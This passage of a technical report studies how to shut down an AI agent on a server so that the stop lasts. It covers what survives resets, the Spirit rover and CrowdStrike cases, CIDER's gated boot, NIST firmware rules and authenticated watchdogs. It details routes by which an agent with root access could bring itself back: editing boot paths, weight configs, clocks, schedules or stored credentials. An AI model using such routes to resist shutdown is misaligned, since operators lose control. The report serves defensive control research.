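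Redundancy loses most of its benefit if even a modest share of failures disable both paths at once. If one failure in ten does so, the yearly-test figure rises from 0.000026 to about 0.00046, which is about 18 times as high. For an AI server, two management commands that pass through the same controller are therefore less reliable than one such command and a breaker on the supply, because the breaker and the controller have little in common that could fail.

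The automatic shutdown at Salem had also failed three days earlier, on 22 February. An operator happened to order a manual shutdown at almost the same moment as the protection system ordered an automatic one. The reactor stopped, and the staff did not notice that the automatic shutdown had failed. Because a successful stop can hide a broken shutdown path, a test record should include which path acted. Status bits such as those on PC Engines' boards can supply this information.

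The estimates also leave out the person who has to press the button. Perez describes an accident on 27 February 2026 in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Every component of the emergency stop worked, but for more than 20 minutes people walked past the marked button without pressing it. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

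With AI systems, the equipment itself is more often missing. Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Among cases where a stop would have been possible, those involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving informational or economic harm mostly lacked someone with the legal authority. Incidents in public databases are not a random sample, so these percentages are weak evidence about AI systems in general. But for agents, building a working stop path still seems to be the first problem.

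### When cutting the power is the wrong stop

When an agent controls machinery, a reset signal that gets through instantly can itself cause an accident. A robot arm without a mechanical brake may drop what it is holding when its motors lose power. A heavy grinding wheel takes longer to stop when its power is cut than when its motor slows it down. Perez points out that an escalator can injure its riders by stopping abruptly.

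IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three stop categories:

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power | Off |
| 1 | Controlled braking, then removal of power | Off |
| 2 | Controlled braking | On |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the machine's risks. Category 2 suits a normal pause, such as a robot holding its position while a worker loads a part. It is not acceptable for an emergency because a faulty command could start the motors moving again.

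Process plants may need a longer sequence, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown and treats separately from the simple stop of an escalator. For instance, operators of a chemical reactor that produces its own heat may have to close the feed while the cooling pumps keep running. A single switch for the whole site would remove the cooling when the plant most needs it. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or comparable procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", although Perez notes that the Act leaves open what counts as a safe state.

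A reset line does not fit neatly into any of the categories, because it stops the processor that calculates the commands but not necessarily the motors that carry them out. When a microcontroller resets, its output pins typically stop driving any voltage. The rest of the circuit then determines whether a motor stops, continues or receives a random signal. Clementine's thruster valves closed on reset, which was the right result for that spacecraft. A designer has to ensure the right result for each output, for example with a resistor that pulls the motor's enable signal to "off" whenever the processor is not driving it.

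The main physical objection to a category 0 stop doesn't apply to an agent without machinery, such as the one answering support tickets. The harm then falls mostly on whatever else shares the power supply. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast disconnecting a single chip with disconnecting an entire data centre, and point out that broader interventions can cause more collateral disruption. An operator who can cut power to one server will probably do so sooner than one whose only switch also takes down a hospital's records.

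Some machinery needs a controlled stop (category 1), which again depends on working equipment to carry out the braking. The braking should not depend on the agent. Instead, the stop button can signal the motor drive directly and start a separate hardware timer, which cuts the power after a fixed delay whether or not the braking has finished. Intel's chipset similarly limits how long it waits for the processor. The delay must be long enough for the machine to slow down safely, and the agent must have no way to extend it.

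## What survives a reset, and can it bring the stopped program back?

A reset stops execution but leaves most of the machine's data in place. The stopped program runs again if that data includes the program, or an instruction to fetch it, and the boot process starts the program or follows the instruction.

### Where state can live

While the support-ticket agent runs, its state is spread across the processor's registers and caches, main memory, the accelerators' memory and the disk. The disk also holds the configuration entry that starts the agent when the server starts. The chipset and firmware keep settings that affect the next start. Other machines may hold backups, queued emails or tasks the agent scheduled there.

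The table shows what happens to each of these on a typical server. The processor reset leaves the power on, the global reset turns it off and back on, and the power cut disconnects the machine from the mains.

| Where the state is | Processor reset | Global reset | Power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor registers and caches | Mostly lost, but some chips keep many registers | Lost | Lost |
| Main memory | Kept until new software overwrites it | Lost | Lost |
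| Accelerator memory | Possibly kept | Lost | Lost |
| Chipset registers on standby power | Kept | Partly kept | Lost |
| Management controller's running software | Kept | Kept | Lost, but restarts with the power |
| Battery-backed settings | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Firmware and disks | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Other machines | Kept | Kept | Kept |

According to Intel, a global reset does not clear the information that a small battery on the board maintains, or the status, configuration and reset-control logic in a part of the chipset that runs on standby power. The chipset needs some of this to carry out the reset and report its cause afterwards. The same exceptions apply when a long press of the power button switches the machine to soft-off. Unplugging the machine cuts the standby power but leaves the battery connected.

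According to Intel, the battery powers a clock and 256 bytes of memory in the 700-series chipset. A large language model's weights take up billions of bytes, so they could not fit in that memory, but a start-up setting could. The clock has an alarm that can wake the machine as much as a month later. An operator who relies on soft-off should test whether an alarm set earlier can turn the machine back on, after both a normal shutdown and a forced one, because the results may differ.

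Malicious code in firmware has survived restarts, and Spring and Radesky warn in *A Call to Action* that it can also survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. The support agent returns without any tampering because a normal start launches it from the disk.

A stop can last even if some of this data survives. Weights on a disk do nothing until a processor runs a program that loads them. Whether the stopped program comes back depends more on what the boot path reads, and how it uses what it reads, than on how much the reset erased.

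### Resuming Linux from its old memory

The crash-recovery system that David and colleagues built in 2007 kept the bootloader from loading a fresh operating system after a watchdog reset. It worked as follows on an ARM processor:

1. The watchdog timer resets the processor. This switches off interrupts and the memory management unit, the circuit that translates the addresses programs use into physical ones.
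2. The modified bootloader recognises a watchdog reset. It skips loading Linux and jumps to the start of the kernel already in memory, which always sits at the same physical address.
3. Recovery code in the kernel switches the memory management unit back on, so the kernel can find its old data again.
4. The recovery code ends the thread (a single line of execution) that was running when the timer ran out. It then turns interrupts and the watchdog timer back on, and the kernel goes back to running the remaining programs.

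The method slows the processor because it requires a "write-through" cache, which sends every change to main memory immediately. Processors often keep recent changes in their caches and copy them to main memory later, but a reset would lose those changes.

Each test ran a program that either decompressed a file or sorted data, with one randomly chosen kernel instruction made to loop forever. The fault occurred only once per run and would not recur if the kernel reached the same instruction again. A recovery counted as successful only if the program's output was identical to that of a run without a fault. When other work could not pre-empt the kernel, the program finished correctly after about half of the lockups, even though the processor had been reset in the middle of the job.

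Most of the other half failed for a reason unrelated to lost data. In 80–100% of the failed recoveries, the lockup happened while the kernel was handling an interrupt, and Linux halts the whole system if it has to end a thread then. Other causes therefore prevented recovery in at most about one lockup in ten. A kernel with a different rule might have recovered more often.

The researchers tried this with Choices, an experimental operating system that can end a thread even during an interrupt. They also found that the ARM processor kept most of its registers through the reset but lost the program counter (ARM's name for the instruction pointer) and the status register. The modified bootloader saved the surviving registers before the recovery code could overwrite them. One of these registers led to a record in memory that the researchers could use to identify the function that had locked up.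 They could then send an error to the locked thread, as if the function had failed, and let the thread try the operation again. This saved the user's program in about 6–9% more lockups than ending the thread did.

An emulator's memory does not decay, so these fault-injection runs provide little evidence of how well real memory chips keep their contents. One Linux tool depends on memory keeping its contents through a restart. It writes the kernel's last error messages to a reserved area for engineers to read afterward. Iordache warns in *Ramoops oops/panic logger* that memory may be "somewhat corrupt" after a hardware reset but is usually restorable, and the tool can add error-correcting codes to repair it. A few wrong bits matter less in a log than in a kernel that has to keep running, so the emulated results are probably optimistic for physical machines.

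The same reset signal ended every running program with the ordinary bootloader, but often ended only a single thread with the modified one. Whether the user's program survived depended on the boot path. A designer who wants a reset to stop an agent has to make sure that the first code to run does not resume anything from old memory, and that the agent cannot change that code.

### Software restarts that preserve programs

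Linux developers have since made it possible to deliberately preserve programs through a restart, but only if software performs the restart. In *Live Update Orchestrator*, Tatashin describes a feature that replaces the kernel while selected programs keep their memory. The old kernel starts the new one directly, without going through the firmware, and passes on a record of which memory to leave alone. A service with many gigabytes of data in memory can then keep using that data instead of rebuilding it.

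The developers intend the feature mainly for cloud companies. Their servers run virtual machines, simulated computers that share the physical hardware, and even a quick restart interrupts all of them. In a talk with the same title, Tatashin (2025) explains that the managing software suspends the virtual machines and exits, their memory stays in place, and they resume under the new kernel. The feature arrived in Linux 6.19. According to the conference talk abstract *Seamless Upgrades with KHO, LUO, and systemd* (All Systems Go!, 2026), it now works with systemd, which starts and supervises services on many Linux systems.

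An administrator who reboots a server to stop an agent could therefore bring it back mid-sentence, but only if the agent ran in a virtual machine that someone had set up to be preserved across reboots. An agent that needs a GPU may not be able to resume this way yet, since in December 2025 Tatashin still listed support for hardware assigned directly to virtual machines as future work.

The kernel also cancels this kind of restart and reports an error if any component cannot save its state at the last moment. A hardware reset avoids both problems because it sends the processor to the firmware, which does not receive the old kernel's record. An emergency procedure should therefore name the hardware reset or forced power-off that the operator has tested, because "reboot the server" is too vague.

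### The Spirit rover's reset loop

A fault can return after a reset even if nothing survives in main memory, as happened with NASA's rover Spirit. Spirit landed on Mars on 4 January 2004 and stopped working normally on 21 January. Reeves and Neilson's *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* traces the failure to how the rover's software kept track of files.

The rover stored its scientific data in flash memory. Each time the software started, it read all the directories there and built a map of them in main memory. The map reserved space for deleted files as well as current ones, so its size depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held. On 21 January the map and the new files together used up the free memory, and the rover soon entered a loop:

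1. The software started and built the map, which took up nearly all the free memory.
2. A task tried to create a file and asked for more memory than was left. Because of a configuration error, the system suspended the task instead of reporting that the request had failed.
3. A health monitor found the suspended task, treated it as a severe error and ordered a reset.
4. After a delay, the computer reset and the software started again.

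The delay was 15 minutes for the first two errors and an hour for the third, and then the pattern repeated. The designers had added it to give controllers on Earth time to step in. This pattern averages two resets an hour, or 48 a day. On 23 January, NASA JPL's *Rover Team Readies for Second Landing While Trying to Mend Spirit* reported more than 60 resets in three days. On 26 January, Rayl (2004), in *Spirit is "In Recovery"*, reported more than 125.

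Spirit had two copies of its flight software and loaded them alternately in case one was damaged. Both copies read the same flash file system, so switching between them made no difference. The rover also lost power, because it could not switch itself off at night. The suspended task had locked the file system, and the shutdown procedure waited for the lock with no time limit. The batteries ran down until a protective circuit disconnected them, and the electronics stayed off until sunlight on the solar panels powered them again. The power loss cleared main memory, but the files that caused the problem were still in flash. Reeves told Rayl (2004), in *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*, that a reset can clear up such a problem completely in many cases, but "Unfortunately in this case it did not."

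Controllers regained control of the rover on 24 January with a command for what the engineers called "crippled mode". Hardware alone processes this command, so it works even when the flight software is malfunctioning. It sets bits in a register that the software checks as it starts. If they are set, the software leaves the flash file system alone and creates an empty one in main memory under the same name. The map of an empty file system is tiny, so the software could start normally. Controllers sent the command repeatedly for more than two and a half hours, then ordered a reset and received usable data. Later that day they told the rover to shut down for 24 hours, and it did.

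The register lost its value whenever the electronics lost power, so the team had to resend the command each Martian day. Six Martian days after regaining control, they deleted many old files, and the rover started from flash without resetting. But the repeated resets had corrupted some of the stored data, so the team erased the flash memory and rebuilt the file system on 4 February. Scientific work resumed the next day.

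Crippled mode is a useful model for stopping an agent, although its purpose was to restore a machine's normal software. Before the software read the storage that caused the trouble, an outside signal directed the boot path to avoid it. But the hardware only set the bits, and the flight software had to check them and comply. Relying on the software was safe on Spirit because the start-up code was sound. An agent that could rewrite the start-up code could remove the check, and the command would have no effect.

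An update in April 2004 made the software enter crippled mode automatically after multiple resets. It also let controllers set a spare bit in non-volatile storage that would keep the rover in this mode even if it lost power. State that survives a reset can therefore help the operator too. A server could use a similar bit to record that its agent must stay off, as long as the agent could not clear it.

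### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Spirit was a single machine with a team of specialists looking after it, but in July 2024 a fault of the same general kind affected millions of machines at once. The security company CrowdStrike sells software that watches Windows computers for signs of attack, and part of it runs inside the Windows kernel. On 19 July, the company sent customers a new version of a data file that tells this software what to look for.

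CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new file required a comparison with a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. Earlier tests missed the mismatch, partly because the test files accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it.

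Restarting did not reliably help because the file stayed on the disk. CrowdStrike's kernel driver loads early in the boot process to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs. After a crash, it loaded again, read the same file and could crash Windows again. Malay Mail's *Microsoft cloud unit investigates Windows OS restart issue amid global outage* (2024) reported that virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud were stuck in a "restarting state". Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

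Some virtual machines recovered after repeated restarts because they downloaded a corrected file, according to *Recovery options for Azure Virtual Machines (VM) affected by CrowdStrike Falcon agent* (Ghai, 2024). 404 Media's *To Fix CrowdStrike Blue Screen of Death Simply Reboot 15 Straight Times* quotes a Microsoft notice that mentions as many as 15 attempts. The crash came after the driver loaded, when Windows next notified the software of a certain kind of event, so some starts probably left enough time for the download.

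Other machines needed a different boot path. In Microsoft's manual repair (*KB5042421*), the user holds the power button for ten seconds and then starts Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential drivers and so avoids the faulty file. For virtual machines, Ghai describes attaching a copy of the disk to a working machine, deleting the file there and putting the repaired disk back. Microsoft also offered to change the boot configuration of affected virtual machines so they could fetch the corrected file. By 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again.

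A machine that fetches files from the network as it starts can download a deleted program as easily as a corrected data file. If the company's servers automatically reinstall missing software from a central store, deleting the support agent from one disk removes it only until the next start. To keep the agent stopped, the operator also has to change the instructions in the central store.

Microsoft later automated some of this repair work. *Resilience in action for Windows devices* (Sandhu, 2025) announced quick machine recovery, which starts a separate recovery environment after critical boot failures and searches Windows Update for a fix. Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* specifies that several attempts to start must fail first. This resembles the automatic crippled mode that Spirit received in 2004, since both count failures and then switch to a different boot path. Neither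 would respond to an unwanted agent whose server starts without errors, because the count of failed starts would stay at zero. An operator would have to order the switch to a different boot path.

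## What must hold about writable state for the stop to last?

After a reset, the boot path determines which program runs next, and it often reads data that the stopped program could have changed. Whether a stop lasts therefore depends on the inputs to the boot path. The notation below is original to this report.

### The condition

Let B(r, w, e) be what the machine runs after a reset. The inputs are:

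- r, the state that the agent cannot write, such as code in read-only memory
- w, the writable state that survives the reset, such as files on the disk
- e, input that reaches the boot path from outside, such as a server's reply or an inserted USB drive

B includes everything that starts without a person's help, even if it starts late. If the support-ticket server boots into ordinary Linux and a scheduled job launches the agent an hour later, the stop has lasted an hour.

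Let S be the set of all pairs (w, e) that the agent could have produced, including the pair that results if it does nothing. A reset guarantees a lasting stop only if:

For every pair (w, e) in S, B(r, w, e) does not run the agent.

The condition concerns what the agent could have done, whether or not it did so. Suppose a start-up script checks a file on the disk in which an operator has recorded that the agent must stay off. An agent with root access could have changed the file or the script, so S contains a pair that brings the agent back. The stop may well last, but only because the agent changed neither.

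Many servers restart or reinstall their software by default, so S includes the case where the agent does nothing. S excludes a fresh approval that only the operator can issue, so the operator can restart the agent later without breaking the condition.

A designer has to consider w and e together. A start-up entry that downloads a program can bring the agent back if a remote server supplies that program, but either one is harmless without the other.

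B is what the boot code actually does, including its bugs. A damaged file might trigger an error in the code that reads it and start a program that the designer meant to exclude. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, warns that any data that firmware reads could expose such flaws.

### Four ways to meet it

The agent returns only if the machine starts, the boot path reads w or e, the agent's data is there when it does, and the boot path accepts that data. Preventing any one of these is enough to make the stop last.

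To prevent the machine from starting, an operator can hold the processor in reset or cut the power upstream. Many computers already have hardware that can hold a processor in reset. According to Regenscheid's draft, the small controller that manages the keyboard and fans is typically the first chip on the board to run code, and it may hold the main processor in reset until it is ready. The agent must not be able to alter the controller or circuit that holds the reset line. While the processor is held or the power is off, the machine can't do any other work.

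If the boot path reads only r, the result is the same whatever the agent wrote. For example, a rescue system in read-only memory might offer an administrator a login and some diagnostic tools. It must not run start-up scripts from the disk, because that would make w an input again. The manufacturer cannot fix bugs in read-only code after sale, and Regenscheid advises manufacturers to weigh this drawback against the strong protection the code provides.

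Erasing w before the boot path reads it replaces the agent's data with a known value. The erasing program must be part of r, or the agent could have changed what it erases. It must also erase every place where relevant state can survive, including the disk and firmware settings. Even then, outside input could reinstall the agent.

The remaining option, a gated boot, lets the boot path read w but run only what an outside authority approves at that moment. It is the most complicated of the four, but it lets the company update its software and use the server for something else after stopping the agent.

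### Why a valid signature is not enough

Many computers already use digital signatures to check their software as they start. The publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the publisher and has not changed since. A boot path that checks signatures rejects a program that an intruder has modified.

But unlike an intruder's program, the support agent was built, tested and signed by the company or its supplier. The operator's decision to stop the agent doesn't change its file or invalidate its signature, so the boot path still accepts it.

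Regenscheid distinguishes between authentic and authorised firmware updates. An update is authentic if the device can verify its source and integrity, and authorised if there is permission to install it. The manufacturer usually provides the means of checking authenticity, and the device's owner usually authorises the installation. The same distinction applies to starting a program, because an agent's signature shows who made it but not whether the owner wants it to run today.

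Old firmware versions cause a similar problem, because a release with a known security hole keeps its valid signature after the manufacturer has fixed the hole. The draft therefore requires update mechanisms to be able to block an unauthorised return to such a version. One common method is to store a minimum version number and refuse anything below it. An operator could use this method against an agent by raising the minimum above every existing release, as long as the agent cannot lower it again.

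An expiry date on the signature is not a reliable alternative, though it looks simpler, because it depends on the machine's clock. A program with root access can usually set the clock, so the time is part of w. The agent could have turned the clock back to a date when the signature was still valid.

### Gated boot in CIDER

*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) describes CIDER, a system that avoids these problems. CIDER recovers small internet-connected devices even after an attacker has taken full control of their software. The accompanying talk gives the example of an attacker who takes over all of California's smart traffic lights. Without a system like CIDER, the owner would have to send workers to reset the lights by hand.

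The owner controls the devices through a server called the hub. The hub dominates a device if it can choose any code and force the device to run it within a limited time. For a traffic light, Xu and colleagues suggest a limit of one hour. The code could be repaired software or a simple routine that flashes the red lights. An operator doesn't need dominance just to stop an agent, because dominance also lets the hub choose what runs instead. A hub that dominates a server can stop an agent running on it by choosing a program that does nothing.

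The talk breaks dominance down into three guarantees. After every reset, the device starts in an unaltered copy of CIDER's boot code. That code hands control only to software that the hub approves. The hub can force a reset within a time limit, using CIDER's authenticated watchdog timer. The first two guarantees satisfy the condition on writable state.

In the simplest version of the design, the gated boot works as follows:

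1. CIDER's code runs immediately after the reset, or after a small amount of fixed code in the chip's read-only memory. It reads a secret that is unique to the device, derives the device's keys, and then blocks all access to the secret until the next reset.
2. It computes a digest of the installed software, which is a short value that changes if the software changes.
3. It asks the hub for a nonce, a random number for one-time use. It signs the digest and the nonce with the device's private key and sends them to the hub.
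4. If the hub's policy allows the software, the hub returns a signed approval that contains the same nonce. If not, the hub names a replacement, which CIDER downloads and installs.
5. CIDER blocks changes to its own code and data, starts the watchdog timer and hands control to the approved software.

The nonce makes the approval current. An agent could have saved every approval that the hub ever sent, but none of them would contain the new number. Two older methods also check software at start-up, and they behave differently:

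| Method | Software that someone has altered | Unaltered software that the owner no longer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Does not start | Starts |
| Authenticated boot | Starts, and the hub receives a report | Starts, and the hub receives a report |
| Gated boot | CIDER replaces it | CIDER replaces it |

Once the approved software is running, CIDER protects itself with latches that only a reset can open. A write latch on CIDER's code lets the device's software read the code but not change it. A read-write latch on the device's secret prevents the software from reading or changing the secret.

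Blocking reads matters because an agent could use a secret to produce outside input. If it knew the device's secret, it could identify itself to the hub as another, approved program and get permission for its own next start. A designer must therefore consider what the agent can read as well as what it can write.

With latches, trusted and untrusted code never need to run at the same time, which Xu and colleagues call isolation in time. In CIDER, the trusted code finishes its work and locks its storage before any untrusted code starts. Operating systems usually separate programs while they run, which takes complicated hardware and has led to many security flaws.

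The condition covers every w that the agent could write, and no test can try them all. CIDER instead limits what the boot code accepts. The running software can pass it only software updates and approvals from the hub. The boot code reads these as raw blocks from the disk and rejects them unless the hub's signature is valid. The library that checks the signature is formally verified, which means its developers proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. The complete system has about 23,000 lines of code, including thousands of lines of ordinary drivers that may contain bugs, but the boot module's drivers never process data that an attacker controls.

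CIDER keeps its network code, which does have to handle such data, in a separate recovery module. The boot code treats this module like any other untrusted program and locks all the latches before starting it. An attacker who takes over the module gains no more than they would by taking over the device's ordinary software.

### Approval in advance, and no answer from the hub

Contacting the hub at every start takes time, so the full design lets running software request approval for its next start. Xu and colleagues call this approval a BootTicket. The boot code generates a new nonce at each start and keeps it where the software can read but not change it. The hub signs a ticket that contains this nonce, and the software saves the ticket on the disk. The next time the device starts, the boot code checks the ticket and skips the call to the hub. The start-up times show how much this saves:

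| Type of start | HummingBoard Edge | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | Nucleo-L476RG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CIDER | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| With a saved ticket | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 4.35 s |
| With a call to the hub | 6.42 s | 8.61 s | 17.50 s |
| With a small software update | 15.60 s | 20.80 s | 30.20 s |

The saving weakens security, because a program that already has a ticket survives one more reset even if the hub has withdrawn its approval. The ticket is part of w and the agent could have obtained it, so the condition fails for the first reset. It holds for the second because the nonce has changed and the hub won't issue another ticket. To stop the program, an operator would have to withdraw the approval and then reset the machine twice.

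The designers suggest a shorter watchdog timeout to limit the delay. If the timer allows a day between resets, a program that got its ticket just before the operator's decision could still run for about two days. For a server that runs an agent, it is probably better to do without tickets, because a stop that works the first time is worth a few extra seconds per start.

The hub may also fail to answer. The agent might cause this by interfering with the network, so silence is one of the values of e in S. For a device that is useless without a connection, Xu and colleagues suggest waiting until the hub answers. For a lift, they suggest a "safe mode" program in write-latched storage, which operates the lift but leaves the network switched off. Both options satisfy the condition, but starting the most recent program would not, although a company that cares mostly about uptime might be tempted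 to do it. The support-ticket server can wait while people answer the tickets.

### Orderly reset and the HummingBoard's storage chip

CIDER's protection depends on an assumption its designers call orderly reset. After a reset, the early boot code must behave the same way whatever software ran before it. Any other device on the board that can reset the main processor, or read and write main memory without the processor's help, must be reset along with it. Otherwise, a network card that kept running an agent's code through the reset could overwrite the boot code in memory.

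The storage that holds the latches must also reset at the same time as the processor. On two of the boards Xu and colleagues used, it did not, and those boards failed in opposite ways.

The HummingBoard Edge, a small computer, stores its software on an eMMC chip, a common type of flash storage. These chips have power-on write protection, a latch that makes parts of the storage read-only until the chip's next reset. On the HummingBoard, however, software could control the wire to the chip's reset pin. A program could therefore have reset the storage chip while the processor kept running, which would have removed the write protection from CIDER's code. Because the processor would not have reset, no trusted code would have run to restore the protection.

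A later version of the eMMC standard solves this by letting software lock the write protection so that it stays on even if a program resets the storage chip. Unlocking it requires a secret number. When an administrator installs CIDER, it sets this number and keeps an encrypted copy, which it can decrypt only before it locks the read-write latch. To change the protected storage, CIDER unlocks the protection and then resets the chip.

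On the Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3, the storage chip's reset pin was not connected to any reset signal. Once CIDER turned on write protection, it therefore stayed on after the processor reset, so CIDER could not have updated its own code. The researchers soldered a wire from the pin to the board's main reset signal so that the processor and the storage chip reset together.

Neither problem concerned the processor's own reset, so a designer who tested only whether the reset button restarted the machine would have missed both. A better test is to trigger every kind of reset the agent's software could cause, on every chip that holds a latch, and then check whether the latch is still locked.

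An ordinary server does not meet the orderly-reset assumption as Xu and colleagues state it. Its management controller can reset the main processor, but an ordinary host reset leaves both that controller and Intel's management engine running. The designer must therefore ensure that the agent can't alter either one, so that both count as part of r. This is harder than on CIDER's small boards, because management controllers run large programs and have a record of serious flaws.

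### Servers with more than one tenant

CIDER assumes that one owner controls the whole device. Many companies instead rent virtual machines on hardware that a cloud provider controls. Röckl, Protsenko and colleagues (2021) extended dominance to this arrangement in *Advanced System Resiliency Based on Virtualization Techniques for IoT Devices*. The provider's hub can force code onto the physical device. If the provider cooperates, each customer's hub can also force code onto that customer's own virtual machine. A "virtual gated boot" checks the software each time a virtual machine starts.

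With this system, a customer could stop an agent in one virtual machine without disturbing the others. If the agent broke out of its virtual machine, the provider could still recover the physical device. But the prototype's trusted code has about 600,000 lines, not counting the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines). That is roughly 26 times as much as in CIDER, so flaws are more likely. Röckl and colleagues note that remote recovery is no longer possible once an attacker compromises the trusted code.

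### Reinstalling the operating system on a schedule

Another approach needs no hub. A self-stabilising system returns to correct behaviour from any state, however corrupted. Dolev and Yagel (2004), in *Toward self-stabilizing operating systems*, proposed automatically reinstalling the operating system at regular intervals and then restarting the machine. They also proposed a version that reinstalls only the executable code and checks the remaining state against rules. A fuller paper, *Towards Self-Stabilizing Operating Systems* (2008), reports prototypes on Intel's Pentium processor.

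The reset schedule must not depend on the operating system that the resets repair. In *Stabilization enabling technology*, Dolev and Haviv (2012) suggested a simple watchdog outside the processor, which they called a periodic reset monitor. The clean copy of the system must also be stored where the running software can't change it, such as in read-only memory.

A full reinstallation resets w to a known value taken from r. It works without a network, and no one has to notice a problem first. But it always restores the same system. If the clean copy includes the support agent, every reinstallation brings the agent back until the operator replaces the copy. CIDER can switch to a different program because the hub's answer can change from one start to the next.

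Checking state against rules avoids having to erase everything, but some of the rules are hard to write. A rule that the start-up list may contain only five named programs is easy to write and check. It is much harder to write one that separates harmless notes from notes that would lead an agent to resume an unwanted task, because the notes are ordinary text.

### What the NIST guidelines require

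NIST's guidelines apply similar ideas to the firmware of ordinary computers. The final version (Regenscheid, 2018) replaced the previous year's draft and kept its three aims of protection, detection and recovery. The guidelines remain in use, and Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* presents them as the standard for firmware in data centres.

Under the draft's protection rules, only a signed update or a person physically at the machine may change firmware. Software running under the operating system must not be able to interfere with the code that enforces this. These rules move firmware from w to r. They also cover "critical data", which includes the boot order, the list of disks and network sources a computer tries to start from, in sequence. An agent that could change the boot order could make the machine start from a disk the agent chose,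 without changing any firmware.

Firmware usually lets other software change such settings through a fixed interface, which checks that each new value has the right format. Regenscheid warns that malicious software can use the interface to make changes that are correctly formatted but wrong. The draft therefore also requires an administrator's authorisation. When that authorisation depends on someone being at the machine, they must give it through something malicious software cannot imitate, such as a dedicated button or a jumper on the circuit board, and not through a remote console.

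The detection rules require checking the firmware before it runs, and the recovery rules require a way to restore a good copy. The draft notes that restoring the version an attacker has already defeated may lead to a cycle of attack and recovery, and that overwriting the damaged version may destroy evidence. Losing evidence is also a risk with an agent, because investigators will probably want its notes and logs. Copying the disk before erasing it, or removing the disk and keeping it, preserves them.

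One recovery rule would be unsafe if an operator applied it to an agent. The rule lets a device treat its settings as "known good" once it has restarted successfully with them. This is a reasonable way to find corrupted settings, but a server running an unwanted agent also restarts successfully. If the recovery system saved that server's configuration as its backup, it would later restore the agent.

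The guidelines cover firmware and its settings, and are not presented as a solution to this problem. They leave out the operating system and the applications, where the agent is, so a server could comply with every rule and still start the agent after each reset. But compliance gives a designer a boot path that the agent can't alter, which gated boot requires.

### One agent server, item by item

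Suppose the company installs a gated boot like CIDER's, without advance tickets, on its support-ticket server. The hub runs on a separate machine. In the worst case, the agent has root access and can change any part of the disk that no latch protects. The operator has withdrawn approval for the agent and now resets the server.

The weights can stay on the disk if no approved program loads them. But companies often run several models with the same loading software, which finds the weights through a configuration setting. Before the stop, the agent could have changed that setting to point to its own weights, so software the hub approved for a translation model would load the agent instead. The hub should therefore approve the program, the configuration and the weights as a single package.

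CIDER's digest covers only the first program that the device loads. Xu and colleagues mention dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks stored data as the system reads it, as a way to extend the check. Checking all the weights at start-up is also practical. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, which a disk that reads five gigabytes per second would take 28 seconds to read.

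Checkpoints are saved copies of the weights from different stages of training. If the hub has only a list of forbidden digests, it will accept an older checkpoint, or a copy of the current weights in which the agent has changed a single number, because neither digest is on the list. The hub therefore needs a list of approved packages and must refuse everything else. This list is also shorter and easier to maintain than a list of every possible variant of the agent.

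Memory files contain notes, not programs, so the boot path has nothing to run. But an approved replacement agent might read the notes and resume the old task. The operator has to decide beforehand whether this counts as the stopped agent running again. If it does, approving the replacement's program and weights is not enough. The operator must also keep the files from the replacement, for example by moving them to storage that only investigators can read.

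A scheduled job on the server's disk can run only if the approved system reads the old schedule, so the approved package should include its own schedule and ignore the one on the disk. A job on another machine might turn the server on, but gated boot would still refuse the agent. It might also send the server a fresh copy of the agent. To keep that copy from running after the boot check has finished, the approved system must not accept new programs from the company's deployment service without the hub's permission.

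Stored credentials, such as passwords and access keys, matter even though they don't run anything, because they determine what the agent could have done before the reset. It could have changed how the server starts if it had the password to the management controller, or approved itself if it had an administrator's account on the hub. Xu and colleagues assume that the hub is secure, which is true for this server only if none of the agent's credentials work on the hub. The key that signs approvals should never be on the agent's server or on any machine the agent can log in to.

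Resetting the server or erasing its disk does not cancel credentials, and the agent may have copied them elsewhere, so the operator has to revoke them at the services that accept them. The best time to do this is while the server is off or in reset, when the agent on that server cannot react. The operator should also check the hub's list of approved packages before letting the server start, in case the agent used a credential to alter it.

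## Is it safer to send a stop signal or to require continuing permission to run?

A gated boot checks a machine's software only when the machine resets, so something still has to cause the reset. An operator can send a signal, for example by pressing a button or sending a command to the management controller. Alternatively, a timer can reset the machine unless the operator keeps authorizing a delay.

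If a cable breaks or someone blocks the network, a stop signal does not arrive and the agent keeps running, whereas a machine that needs continuing permission resets when its timer runs out. An agent could therefore avoid a stop signal by interfering with the network, but under a permission scheme it would only cut off its own permission. However, an accidental network fault can also stop a permission-based machine that its operators want to keep running.

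### How the authenticated watchdog timer works

An ordinary watchdog timer accepts its servicing signal from whatever software is running, but CIDER's authenticated watchdog timer accepts only messages that the hub has signed. Xu and colleagues give the timer three functions:

1. AWDT_Init(T, K) starts the timer, which will reset the device after T seconds. K is the hub's public key, which the timer uses to check signatures.
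2. AWDT_GetNonce returns a new nonce.
3. AWDT_PutTicket gives the timer a deferral ticket, which contains the nonce, a number of seconds and the hub's signature on both. If the nonce and the signature are correct, the timer adds that number of seconds to the time left.

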